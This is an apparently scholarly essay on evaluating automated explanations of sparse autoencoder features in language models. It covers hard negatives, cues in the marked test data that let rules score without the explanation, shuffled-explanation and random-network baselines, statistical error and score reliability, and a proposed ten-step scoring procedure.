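The score is the harmonic mean of coverage and boundary rejection. If a neuron responds to pets and the explanation is "animal", a text about a flamingo fits the explanation but does not activate the neuron, so coverage falls. If the explanation is "dog", a text about a cat does not fit the explanation but activates the neuron, so boundary rejection falls.

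On 100 features, the agent's explanations scored 91.4 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for SAGE, an earlier agent. The new agent's first attempts scored 82.1 per cent, so revision accounts for 9.3 points of the 13.1-point difference. Because the new agent revised its explanations using the same measure, the comparison may exaggerate its advantage on another test.

Boundary texts are useful only if the model writes ones close to the concept in the explanation. A rare feature is inactive on almost any text, so easy boundary texts would give any explanation a high rejection rate. Puri and colleagues sample natural texts instead of having a model write negatives, because telling a model to avoid a concept can bias what it writes. Sampling avoids this bias but brings back the problem of easy negatives.

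The agent may also respond to a low rejection rate in the wrong way. If the feature fires on texts outside the explanation, the explanation is probably too narrow. Liu and colleagues have the agent add exclusions and write harder boundary texts rather than broaden the explanation. This makes sense if the explanation was so loose that the boundary texts fitted it, but otherwise it makes a narrow explanation narrower. When activation coverage is low, the agent narrows the explanation to the tokens that activated the feature.

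Texts written to activate a feature may also cover only part of what it responds to. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trains a model to write texts that strongly activate a feature. Explanations based on these texts covered 38 per cent of the other texts that activate the feature, compared with 71 per cent for explanations based on natural examples. By one measure of diversity, a set of eight written texts contained the equivalent of 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for natural ones.

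This evidence concerns writing explanations rather than testing them, but it shows what could happen if an agent kept revising an explanation to suit a few written texts. The training rewarded only the strongest match, which probably reduced variety. An ordinary language model that saw 16 natural examples wrote more varied texts, with a diversity of 3.4. A model writing from an explanation alone has no such examples.

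A lack of variety can also favour a broad explanation. If asked to write about animals, a model might write mostly about dogs and cats. A neuron that responds to pets would fire on nearly all of these texts, so the explanation "animal" would look precise. Model-written texts therefore work best for checking whether an explanation is too broad, alongside natural activating texts that show what it misses.

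### The cost of hard negatives

Hard negatives make scores difficult to compare across features. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may have few close neighbours, while one for plural nouns in algebra may have dozens. An AUC of 0.65 could therefore mean a poor explanation for the first feature but a good one for the second. Comparing SAEs of different sizes is also risky, because features in a larger SAE probably have closer neighbours and therefore harder negatives.

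Hard negatives are more useful for comparing explanations of the same feature, provided that every explanation is tested on the same texts. Boundary texts do not meet this condition if a model writes a new set for each explanation. A tester could avoid this by pooling the texts written for all the explanations and scoring each explanation on the whole pool.

Scores on hard negatives also cannot be used directly to estimate precision in ordinary text. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1 per cent of texts, and a scorer accepts 80 per cent of activating texts, 40 per cent of hard negatives and 0.02 per cent of other negatives. If hard negatives make up 0.2 per cent of all negatives, the overall false-alarm rate is

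F = 0.002 × 0.4 + 0.998 × 0.0002 = 0.001

and precision is 44 per cent. Using the rate of 40 per cent from the hard negatives alone would give a precision of 0.2 per cent.

The correct calculation needs the share of ordinary texts that are hard negatives. That share is hard to define when the negatives come from a similarity search and unknown when a model writes them, but a tester can count it when they all contain a particular word. In the "stop" example, the word occurs once in 10,000 tokens, so about 0.32 per cent of 32-token texts contain it, and one in 20 of those activates the feature. If the tester collects 50 negatives that contain the word, a scorer using the explanation "the word stop" will accept all of them. From this result and the counts, the tester can calculate that the explanation's precision is about 5 per cent.

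## How much of a score would remain without the explanation?

A scorer can reach an AUC of 1, separating every activating text in a test from every non-activating one, without using the explanation. If all the activating texts were short and all the others long, it could do so by judging length. Graded answers and forced choice remove the effect of the scorer's threshold, but they don't remove differences between the two groups of texts.

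Researchers have found this problem in other tests of language models. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, but it can often guess the answer from the wording of the second sentence alone. Chen looked for similar cues in the data used to score explanations.

### Guessing from the marks

Chen took 1,001 past fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. A run typically has 20 activating texts and five non-activating ones. The activating texts are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation, so 91.3 per cent of them peak on the ninth token. The pipeline marks the strongly active tokens, so the ninth token nearly always has a mark. In non-activating texts, the marks are in arbitrary positions, rarely at the centre.

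Answering yes whenever the centre token is marked, while ignoring both the explanation and the words of the text, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that scored the same items reached 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code produced them. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in non-activating texts. If those positions were completely random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be due to chance.

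A second rule avoids this uncertainty because it uses only the number of marks. In activating texts, the pipeline marks tokens with at least 30 per cent of the text's peak activation. In non-activating texts, it bases the number of marks on how many tokens in the activating texts have any activation at all. Non-activating texts therefore have more marks on average (3.6 versus 1.9). The rule classifies texts with the number of marks used for non-activating texts as non-activating and all others as activating, and it scores 0.969.

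The cues differ between pipelines, as the balanced accuracies in this table show.

| Fuzzing data | Rule using one position | Rule using the number of marks | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, 12 Gemma 2 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current pipeline | 0.978 | 0.944 | – |

The Gemma texts are longer and not centred, so the central position is of little use for telling positives from negatives, but the number of marks still distinguishes them. EleutherAI's current code no longer centres texts by default, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a negative, while only 4.3 per cent of positives have a mark there.

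Detection tests use unmarked texts, so none of these rules can work on them, but the tests can still have other flaws. Chen found that EleutherAI's code uses the same random seed to draw texts for the explainer and for the test, so 10 of the 50 test texts for each feature were also among the explainer's examples.

### The most that a rule can score

The balanced accuracy of any rule is ½(1 + H − F). If a rule uses only the marks, its hit rate and false-alarm rate can differ only as far as the marks themselves differ between positives and negatives. Statisticians measure that difference by the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest gap between the two groups in the probability of any set of mark patterns. So

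balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

In EleutherAI's pipeline, the 25th token has a mark in every negative and in 4.3 per cent of positives. For rules that look only at this token, TV is 1 − 0.043 = 0.957 and the bound is 0.978, which the rule in the table reaches. If marks had the same distribution in both groups, TV would be 0 and no such rule could score above 0.5.

Simulation has a similar weakness when texts are centred. Suppose a feature fires only on the central token of each text. A prediction of 1 for that token and 0 for all others then has a correlation with the real activations of

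r = √((1 − q) / (1 − q + κ²))

where q is the share of tokens that are central and κ is the standard deviation of the central activations divided by their mean. With 17-token texts and κ = 0.5, r is 0.89, whatever the explanation. Real features also fire on other tokens, which lowers the figure. On 49 GPT-2 features, the central prediction scored 0.720. Jev, the typed decision model, scored 0.478 using the explanations, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.386.

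In OpenAI's simulation data, the cue is the order of the excerpts. Chen's rule, from the discussion of the "stop" neuron, used this order and scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it can't have used this rule.

No prediction that stays constant within each excerpt can score more than the correlation ratio, η. Its square is the share of the variation in activations that lies between excerpts, as opposed to between tokens of the same excerpt. On OpenAI's neurons, η averages 0.288. If η̂ is the same ratio for the predictions, the whole score splits into two parts:

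r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w measures how well the predictions follow the activations within excerpts, and r_b measures how well the average predictions for excerpts match their average activations. Jev scored 0.197 on OpenAI's data, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from the r_b term, so Jev was mainly better at predicting which excerpts were active.

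### Do scorers use the cues?

A cue in the data does no harm if scorers ignore it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from fuzzing items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Chen found 16 such items for each of three language models: 11 activating texts without a central mark and five non-activating texts with one. The models accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 activating texts, and all three rejected all five non-activating texts. The sample is small, but the results clearly suggest that the models did not follow the rule.

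The evidence on the number of marks is less clear. The language models tended to do well on the same features as the count rule, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The models might have used the count, or some features might fire more sharply and be easier for both.

Chen also tested whether the central cue changes the ranking of features, by comparing Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on the stored, centred texts with its scores on ordinary text cut at random positions. Before the analysis, Chen wrote down that the cue would count as harmful if the stored-text scores agreed more closely with the central prediction's scores than with Jev's ordinary-text scores. This criterion was not met, because the stored-text scores had a rank correlation of 0.512 with the central prediction's scores and 0.732 with the ordinary-text scores.

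This result makes it unlikely that the cue determines the ranking, but the cue could still have a smaller effect. On Chen's artificial rankings, the test detected the cue every time only when the cue had a weight of at least 0.7 in the mixture. The study also used only one scorer and one SAE.

Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored texts to 0.331 on ordinary text, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The two sets of texts also differ in length and in their share of non-activating texts, so the cue may account for only part of the fall. Whatever caused it, comparing raw scores from different pipelines is unsafe.

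Scorers trained on such data are more at risk than scorers that only follow a prompt. Chen trained a small model on the explanations and stored texts of 360 features to predict which tokens were active. On 100 other features, it scored 0.526. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83 per cent as much. On ordinary text, the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

### Removing the cues

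Cutting texts at random positions removes the central cue. Chen took 64-token stretches of ordinary text in which the peak could be anywhere and recomputed the activations. Predicting activity at the centre then scored 0.003, and the best single position for all features, chosen afterwards, scored 0.015. Joining four centred texts into one passage was easier but did not work, because it moved the peaks to four predictable places. Predicting activity in those places scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

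Anyone who recomputes activations has to include the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Without it, the first ordinary token gets abnormally large internal values. The median correlation between recomputed activations and Neuronpedia's was 0.98 with the token and 0.08 without it.

For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. Both groups would then have the same distribution of marks, so any rule based on marks alone would have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or test it.

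A shuffled explanation works as a check even when nobody knows what the cues are. The tester gives the scorer the same texts with the explanation of another feature. All the cues in the texts and marks remain, so any score above chance must come from them or from a coincidental resemblance between the two features. On ordinary text, shuffling reduced Jev's simulation score from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama's from 0.194 to 0.019. In a detection test on 50 features, it reduced Jev's AUC from 0.893 to 0.499.

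The check is most reliable with graded answers, because a scorer may reject almost everything when the explanation is wrong. Suppose the marks add one standard deviation of evidence to activating texts, but with the wrong explanation the scorer's threshold is three standard deviations above the average non-activating text. The scorer then accepts 2.3 per cent of activating texts and 0.1 per cent of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 0.51, which suggests that the marks have no influence, but its AUC is 0.76.

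Leaving the explanation blank is a poor substitute for shuffling. Chen's trained model kept only 12 per cent of its score when given a blank, although the version trained without explanations scored higher than that from the texts alone. The first model may have done badly because its training included no blanks.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Another kind of baseline changes the network instead of the texts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the trained models and several versions with random weights, including the models' own weights from before training. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing and detection.

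The scores for trained and random networks were often similar. The fuzzing curves overlapped on the largest model and were further apart on the smallest. But the pipeline didn't give high scores to everything. When Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, scores fell nearly to chance.

The random networks differ from this last version in one important way: they still receive the same vector whenever the same token occurs. Suppose an input x is a combination of a few concepts or words, x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero strengths and D contains a direction for each. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

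Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the list z has not, so an SAE may still find it. A real network is more than one matrix, but toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may even strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their results.

Many features of the random networks respond to single words, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If a share pᵢ of the total activation falls on token i, the entropy is

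entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of the tokens a feature fires on is 0 bits if it fires on only one token and 2 bits if it fires equally on four. In the random networks, entropy was usually low, and features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. Only the trained network also had features that fired on many different tokens and still scored well, a difference that does not show up in the average score.

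In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. In their main comparison, each feature's decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction throughout training. GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations and judged 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts for each of 200 features. Its accuracy was 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

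This is weaker evidence against the score than it first seems. An explanation describes when a feature fires, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder was trained freely. The limit on the decoder is also fairly loose. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with some unrelated direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. The interpretability scores also come from a single run.

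### Easy features or a faulty score?

A feature that fires on "tasks" and nothing else is easy to explain, and an accurate explanation of it deserves a high score even if the feature comes from a random network. But the results undermine the conclusion that an SAE with a high average score must have found something the language model learned. Heap and colleagues also limit their claim in this way, and say that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones.

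But easy features can't fully explain the scores, because some of them got poor explanations. One feature of a random network fired on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Another fired on the letters "lat", and its explanation covered common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives in various contexts. A test that gives high scores to explanations like these is flawed.

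Harder negatives would not necessarily make trained networks score higher than random ones. If a feature fires on "tasks" wherever the word occurs, no search will find a counterexample to the explanation "the word tasks". A trained feature that fires on a word only in certain contexts is much harder to describe, so its score would probably drop more. A fair comparison has to match features by complexity, for example by entropy. A tester could also score the feature's most common active token as a separate explanation. If that token scores as well as the full explanation, the test gives no evidence that the rest of the explanation is right.

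Researchers can use random networks in a formal test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes applying the whole interpretability method to B randomised networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + B)

With 19 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05. The choice of score also matters, because trained and random networks might have similar average explanation scores but differ in the share of features with both high entropy and a high score.

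Some other measures of SAEs pass this kind of check and some do not. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested SAEs on an image model. A score that matches features to human-labelled concepts was clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations than for trained SAEs. Another measure, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

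### What to report beside a score

Chen proposes choosing a set of rules in advance that don't use the explanation, and reporting the best rule's result next to the scorer's on the same items. The set should include always answering yes and always answering no. By this standard, a score is evidence about the explanation only if it beats every rule and falls to the best rule's level or lower when the scorer is given a shuffled explanation. The table applies this standard to Chen's results.

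| Test | Scorer | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation | Best explanation-free rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fuzzing (balanced accuracy) | Language models | 0.838 | – | 0.979 |
| OpenAI's neurons (correlation) | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 |
| Ordinary text (correlation) | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Ordinary text (correlation) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

Chen chose the rules in the last three rows after seeing the data, so their scores are slightly too high. A stricter comparison on ordinary text uses the real activations to pick the best position for each feature, and scores 0.171. Jev clearly beats that, but Llama does not.

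The result on OpenAI's neurons shows why both comparisons are necessary. Jev's score falls almost to zero with a shuffled explanation, so Jev uses the explanations. But a rule that uses no explanation scores higher than Jev's 0.197, so that score isn't evidence that the explanations describe the neurons well. Every explanation score should appear beside two others on the same items: the same scorer's score with shuffled explanations, and the score of the best explanation-free rule. A claim that an SAE has found what a model learned also needs a comparison with a randomised network.

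## How many examples does a trustworthy score need?

A scorer may beat every explanation-free rule on one set of texts by luck and lose to them on the next. The standard error of a score measures this luck as the typical distance between the score an explanation gets on a limited test and the score it would get on unlimited similar texts.

### The standard error of an AUC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula that also works for detection tests with graded answers. If the true AUC is A, and the test has n₁ activating and n₀ non-activating texts, then

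SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

The AUC is a share of n₁ × n₀ pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because one oddly rated text affects every pair that contains it. Q₁ and Q₂ account for this. Q₁ is the probability that two random activating texts both get higher ratings than one random non-activating text. Q₂ is the probability that one activating text gets a higher rating than two non-activating ones. If the evidence follows exponential distributions, both depend only on A:

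Q₁ = A/(2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

For an AUC of 0.8, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 100 texts of each kind, the numerator is 0.16 + 99 × 0.0267 + 99 × 0.0711 = 9.84. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.031. With SAEBench's 4 activating texts and 10 negatives, the standard error is 0.148.

| Activating texts | Non-activating texts | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
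|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.148 | 0.51 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.102 | 0.60 to 1 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.053 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.031 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

On the smallest test, an AUC of 0.8 is barely distinguishable from guessing. Estimating the AUC to within 0.05 takes about 150 activating and 150 non-activating texts, and estimating it to within 0.02 takes about 940 of each. With only 100 activating texts, raising the number of non-activating texts from 100 to 10,000 hardly helps, because the activating texts then limit the accuracy of the AUC. But bounding precision for a rare feature can take thousands of non-activating texts.

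The formula is approximate, but *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* found that, on 40 drug-discovery data sets, it agreed closely with a method that uses the whole ROC curve. The two methods differed most on the data sets with only 8 and 16 positives, so the figure for 4 activating texts is a rough guide at best.

Yes-or-no answers have a simpler formula. The standard error of balanced accuracy is

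SE = ½ × √(H(1 − H)/n₁ + F(1 − F)/n₀)

With H = 0.8 and F = 0.2, this gives 0.028 for 100 texts of each kind and 0.118 for 4 and 10.

Testing two explanations on the same texts gives a more precise comparison than testing each on a separate set of the same size. If the shared texts happen to be easy, both scores rise, so the difference between them changes less. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) uses the correlation between the two areas to reduce the standard error of their difference. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.031, the standard error of the difference is 0.044 on separate texts, but 0.020 on shared texts if the correlation is 0.8. A lead of 0.05 would then be convincing only on the shared texts.

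### When d-prime is infinite

A small test often produces no misses or no false alarms, which makes d′ infinite because z is infinite at 0 and 1. If an explanation has a true d′ of 2 and the scorer is neutral, a test with 4 activating texts and 10 negatives has a 59 per cent chance of giving an infinite d′.

The correction used earlier, called log-linear, keeps d′ finite. If the scorer gets all 14 texts right, then

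H = (4 + 0.5)/(4 + 1) = 0.90

F = (0 + 0.5)/(10 + 1) = 0.045

d′ = 1.28 + 1.69 = 2.97

The highest d′ this test can produce is 2.97, so it underestimates any explanation whose true d′ is above that. It also underestimates explanations with a lower d′ on average. When the true d′ is 2, the corrected estimates average 1.79, with a standard deviation of 0.65. With 100 texts of each kind, the average is within 0.01 of the true value.

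*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compares the log-linear correction with another common one. The other correction changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of texts of that kind. The choice matters in small tests. With ten texts of each kind and a true d′ of 2, the log-linear correction gives 1.9 on average and the other gives 2.1. A tester who uses d′ on small tests should name the correction and use the same one throughout.

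### Five draws of the same features

These calculations assume that only the texts vary. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when other parts of the pipeline vary too. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in most experiments, and calculated four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, the measure from *FADE*. In separate experiments, they changed

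- the corpus, using the Pile (a mixed collection, mostly of web text), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub
- the random draw, taking ten texts from each feature's 100 most strongly activating ones, five times
- the explainer, using Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation.

Gemini Flash was always the scorer. Each new draw led to a new explanation as well as a new score.

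To summarise the results, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares how much features differ from one another with how much the same feature's score changes between conditions:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps its score in every condition. If features differ by a standard deviation of 0.1, and each feature's score also varies by 0.1 from run to run, the ICC is 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues count 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.5 as poor. An estimate can be slightly negative when features' average scores differ less than they would by chance.

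| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Detection is the most stable score overall, but a new random draw changes it so much that only 18 per cent of its variance for Pythia and 7 per cent for Apertus reflects lasting differences between features. The low figures for corpus are less worrying than those for a random draw, because a feature may really be easier to explain in one kind of text than in another.

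The small number of texts is probably a large part of the problem. With at most ten texts of each kind, a single answer can change a detection score by 0.05. That is about as much as scores typically differ between features, since the standard deviation of the scores within each draw was only 0.05 to 0.06 on both models.

Averaging several draws would help. If their errors are independent, the reliability of the average of m draws is

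m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus.

Average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws on Pythia, and between 0.599 and 0.604 on Apertus, so they did not reveal this instability. But the ten highest-scoring features were mostly different from one draw to another. The published overlap measure converts to an average of about 0.9 shared features out of ten on Pythia and 0.6 on Apertus, where chance alone would give 0.4 and 0.6. Picking the best-explained features for further study from a single draw is therefore almost random. Ties must contribute to the low overlap, since scores in steps of 0.05 can't fully rank 200 features.

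Even the average simulation and purity scores varied across draws. On Pythia, mean simulation scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. For one feature, all five explanations described algebraic equations in nearly the same words, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score stayed at 0.65.

Independent chance in the choice of each feature's texts can't explain differences this large between averages, because it would mostly cancel out over more than 150 features. Simulation and purity also each rank the five draws in the same order on both models, although the models have no features in common. Something shared by all features in a draw probably affected the scores. For example, a random seed may have picked the same positions from every feature's list of texts. If so, part of the instability of these two scores comes from how this study made its draws.

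### Does the pipeline outweigh the SAE?

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs on each language model. They divided the variation in scores among the five choices, leaving out stable differences between features. SAE design accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in detection scores on Apertus and at most 3 per cent in every other case. The corpus accounted for the most variation in detection scores, at 60 and 46 per cent on the two models, while the draw accounted for the most in simulation and purity scores. The pipeline choices together accounted for more variation than SAE design for every score on both models.

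This is strong evidence that scores from different papers are not comparable unless the pipelines match. It is weaker evidence against comparing SAEs tested with the same pipeline, because those comparisons average over many features, which reduces noise that is independent between features. On Apertus, mean detection was 0.70 for one SAE design and 0.62 for the other two, a difference far too large to be due to chance over hundreds of features.

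But pipeline settings can change averages by as much. The SAE that scored 0.70 in that comparison scored 0.62 in the experiment on explainers, with the same corpus, explainer and scorer. The two experiments sampled different features, but that should change the average by only about 0.01, so some other setting probably differed. The study also used one scorer and one layer of each model, and its estimates of the shares are approximate.

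### Pooling across features

When single scores are this noisy, the highest ones are mostly due to luck. Suppose 250 features all have a true AUC of 0.7 and each measured score has a standard error of 0.1. The top ten scores would average about 0.92, but the same ten features would average about 0.7 when scored again on new texts.

A hierarchical model corrects for this by estimating all the features together. It assumes that their true scores come from a common distribution, and moves each measured score towards the average by an amount that depends on its noise. In the simplest case,

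estimate = average + ICC × (score − average)

Detection scores on Pythia averaged 0.62 across draws, with an ICC of 0.18. For a feature that scored 0.75 in one draw, the best estimate is therefore about 0.64.

The same idea works for d′. The model gives each feature its own sensitivity and threshold, with

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

and assumes that d′ and c vary across features according to normal distributions. It then fits the counts of hits and false alarms directly. A feature with no false alarms needs no correction, because the other features show which values of d′ are plausible.

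Adding up the counts of all features can underestimate sensitivity when the scorers' thresholds differ. Suppose two features both have a d′ of 2, one with a lenient scorer (H = 0.977, F = 0.5) and one with a strict scorer (H = 0.5, F = 0.023). Their combined rates are 0.74 and 0.26, which give a d′ of 1.28, lower than that of either feature.

Even a proper hierarchical model can obscure how good individual explanations are. If half of the explanations are useless, with a d′ of 0, and half have a d′ of 3, the average of 1.5 describes none of them. A model that assumes one bell-shaped distribution will also pull the estimates for unusual features towards the rest, so rare excellent or terrible explanations look closer to average than they are. Fitting a separate distribution for each band of firing rate would reduce this problem. When a single feature matters, such as one that someone plans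 to use as a safety monitor, it is better to collect more texts for that feature.

### Averages over 1,000 features

Benchmarks of whole SAEs are much less noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. On an SAE with 65k features for Gemma 2 2B, the interpretability score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. Each run drew its own sample of 1,000 features, and the standard deviation fell to 0.002 when every run used the same sample.

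Chanin multiplies the standard deviation by 3.93 to find the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can establish. The factor allows for noise in both scores and for the uncertainty of a standard deviation based on only five runs. The result is 0.016, which is small enough for most comparisons.

This is consistent with the instability that van der Ben and colleagues found. Averaging over 1,000 features divides independent noise by about 32, so a standard deviation of 0.002 for the average implies one of about 0.06 for a single feature, or roughly one changed answer out of SAEBench's 14. The benchmark can therefore give a precise average even when the scores for individual features are unreliable.

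Even a precise average score may not distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, each from three random starting points, and scored them repeatedly during training. The choice of variant accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in the interpretability score, which Chanin treats as weak evidence of a real difference. The random starting point accounted for 11 per cent and changes during training for 72 per cent. Checking whether a ranking holds requires training more copies of each variant, because testing one copy more thoroughly would not show whether another would rank the same.

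### What more texts cannot fix

Using more texts reduces only the error that comes from the choice of texts. For example, if a feature's score with ten texts of each kind varies by 0.10 depending on which texts are chosen, and by 0.05 depending on how the explainer words its explanation, more texts would reduce the 0.10 but not the 0.05.

| Texts of each kind | Error from texts | Error from the explanation | Total |
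|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.05 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.051 |

Adding 90 texts of each kind nearly halves the total error, but adding another 900 barely changes it. After that, the explainer's average score would become more accurate only with several explanations per feature. If the aim is to judge one particular explanation, its wording is not a source of error, so more texts keep reducing the error.

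Some errors don't shrink with any kind of repetition. A million texts of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around a wrong score, but they would not correct balanced accuracy for a very strict scorer, remove a cue in the marked tokens or make random negatives harder.

In one of Chanin's checks, an SAE with random weights, adjusted so that about as many features fired as in the real SAE, had an interpretability score of 0.694, with a standard deviation of 0.012 over three runs. The real SAE scored 0.790 in the same test. The random SAE's score is below the 0.714 that always answering no can get on SAEBench, though someone who saw only that score might take it for a modest success.

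## What would a corrected evaluation look like in practice?

Many current papers still use small tests with only random negatives. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), GPT-4o mini wrote each explanation and then judged ten texts, five that activated the feature and five random ones, and the score was its accuracy. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its explanations share the bias towards breadth that Gao and colleagues described. In an informal check, language models turned some of these explanations into regular expressions, which are search patterns that a computer can match exactly. About half of those explanations were almost perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

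The procedure below is a proposal that combines the corrections from the earlier sections. It is not an established standard, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole. The sample sizes suit a feature that fires on about one text in 200.

1. Choose a corpus, a text length and the activation above which the feature counts as active. Measure the firing rate on texts of that length, and keep the test texts separate from those the explainer sees.
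2. Take 200 activating texts, 20 from each tenth of the feature's activations when ranked by strength. Cut them so that the activation can fall anywhere in the text.
3. Take 10,000 random negatives by sampling ordinary texts and removing any that activate the feature.
4. Take 200 hard negatives, such as texts that share a word with the activating ones, and count how common they are in the corpus if possible. Use the same texts for every explanation of the feature.
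5. Show the scorer the explanation and one text at a time, and record the log odds of a yes.
6. Calculate one AUC against the random negatives and another against the hard ones.
7. Choose a threshold on other texts, and report it with the hit rate and both false-alarm rates.
8. Calculate precision in ordinary text from the hit rate, the false-alarm rate on random negatives and the firing rate.
9. Repeat the test with another feature's explanation, and score the best rule that uses no explanation.
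10. Give an interval for every number. After picking the best of several explanations, score the winner again on new texts.

Step 3 follows *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which scores explanations on a random sample of the texts under study, such as survey answers about inflation, so the score describes a known population. However, the study counts an explanation as good if its accuracy is above 0.75. It takes this cutoff from the median detection score of Paulo and colleagues, who test on equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. For a feature that fires on one text in 200, always answering no would be 99.5 per cent accurate on a random sample. The study also defines precision and hit-rate versions of its score, which would avoid this problem. Even so, a random sample of 10,000 texts would contain only about 50 that activate such a feature, so step 2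 collects activating texts separately.

The last step matters because small tests often rank the wrong explanation first. Chen scored 105 explanations of 49 features on about ten texts per feature. When Chen split each feature's texts in half, the top-scoring explanation differed between the halves for 25 to 31 per cent of the features, although most features had only two or three explanations. A report on many features also needs to state how many had too few activating texts to test. As van der Ben and colleagues point out, the corpus determines which features a tester can score, so the untested features are not a random sample.

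### Three explanations of a "stop" feature

Suppose a feature fires on "stop" when an earlier negation applies to it, which happens in 0.5 per cent of texts. The hard negatives all contain "stop" without such a negation, as in "Don't worry, the bus will stop here". All the counts are invented, and negated "stop" is far more common here than in the earlier example.

| Explanation | Hits (of 200) | False alarms, random (of 10,000) | False alarms, hard (of 200) |
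|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop after a negation" | 180 | 5 | 20 |
| "the word stop" | 196 | 50 | 190 |
| "commands and refusals" | 190 | 800 | 180 |

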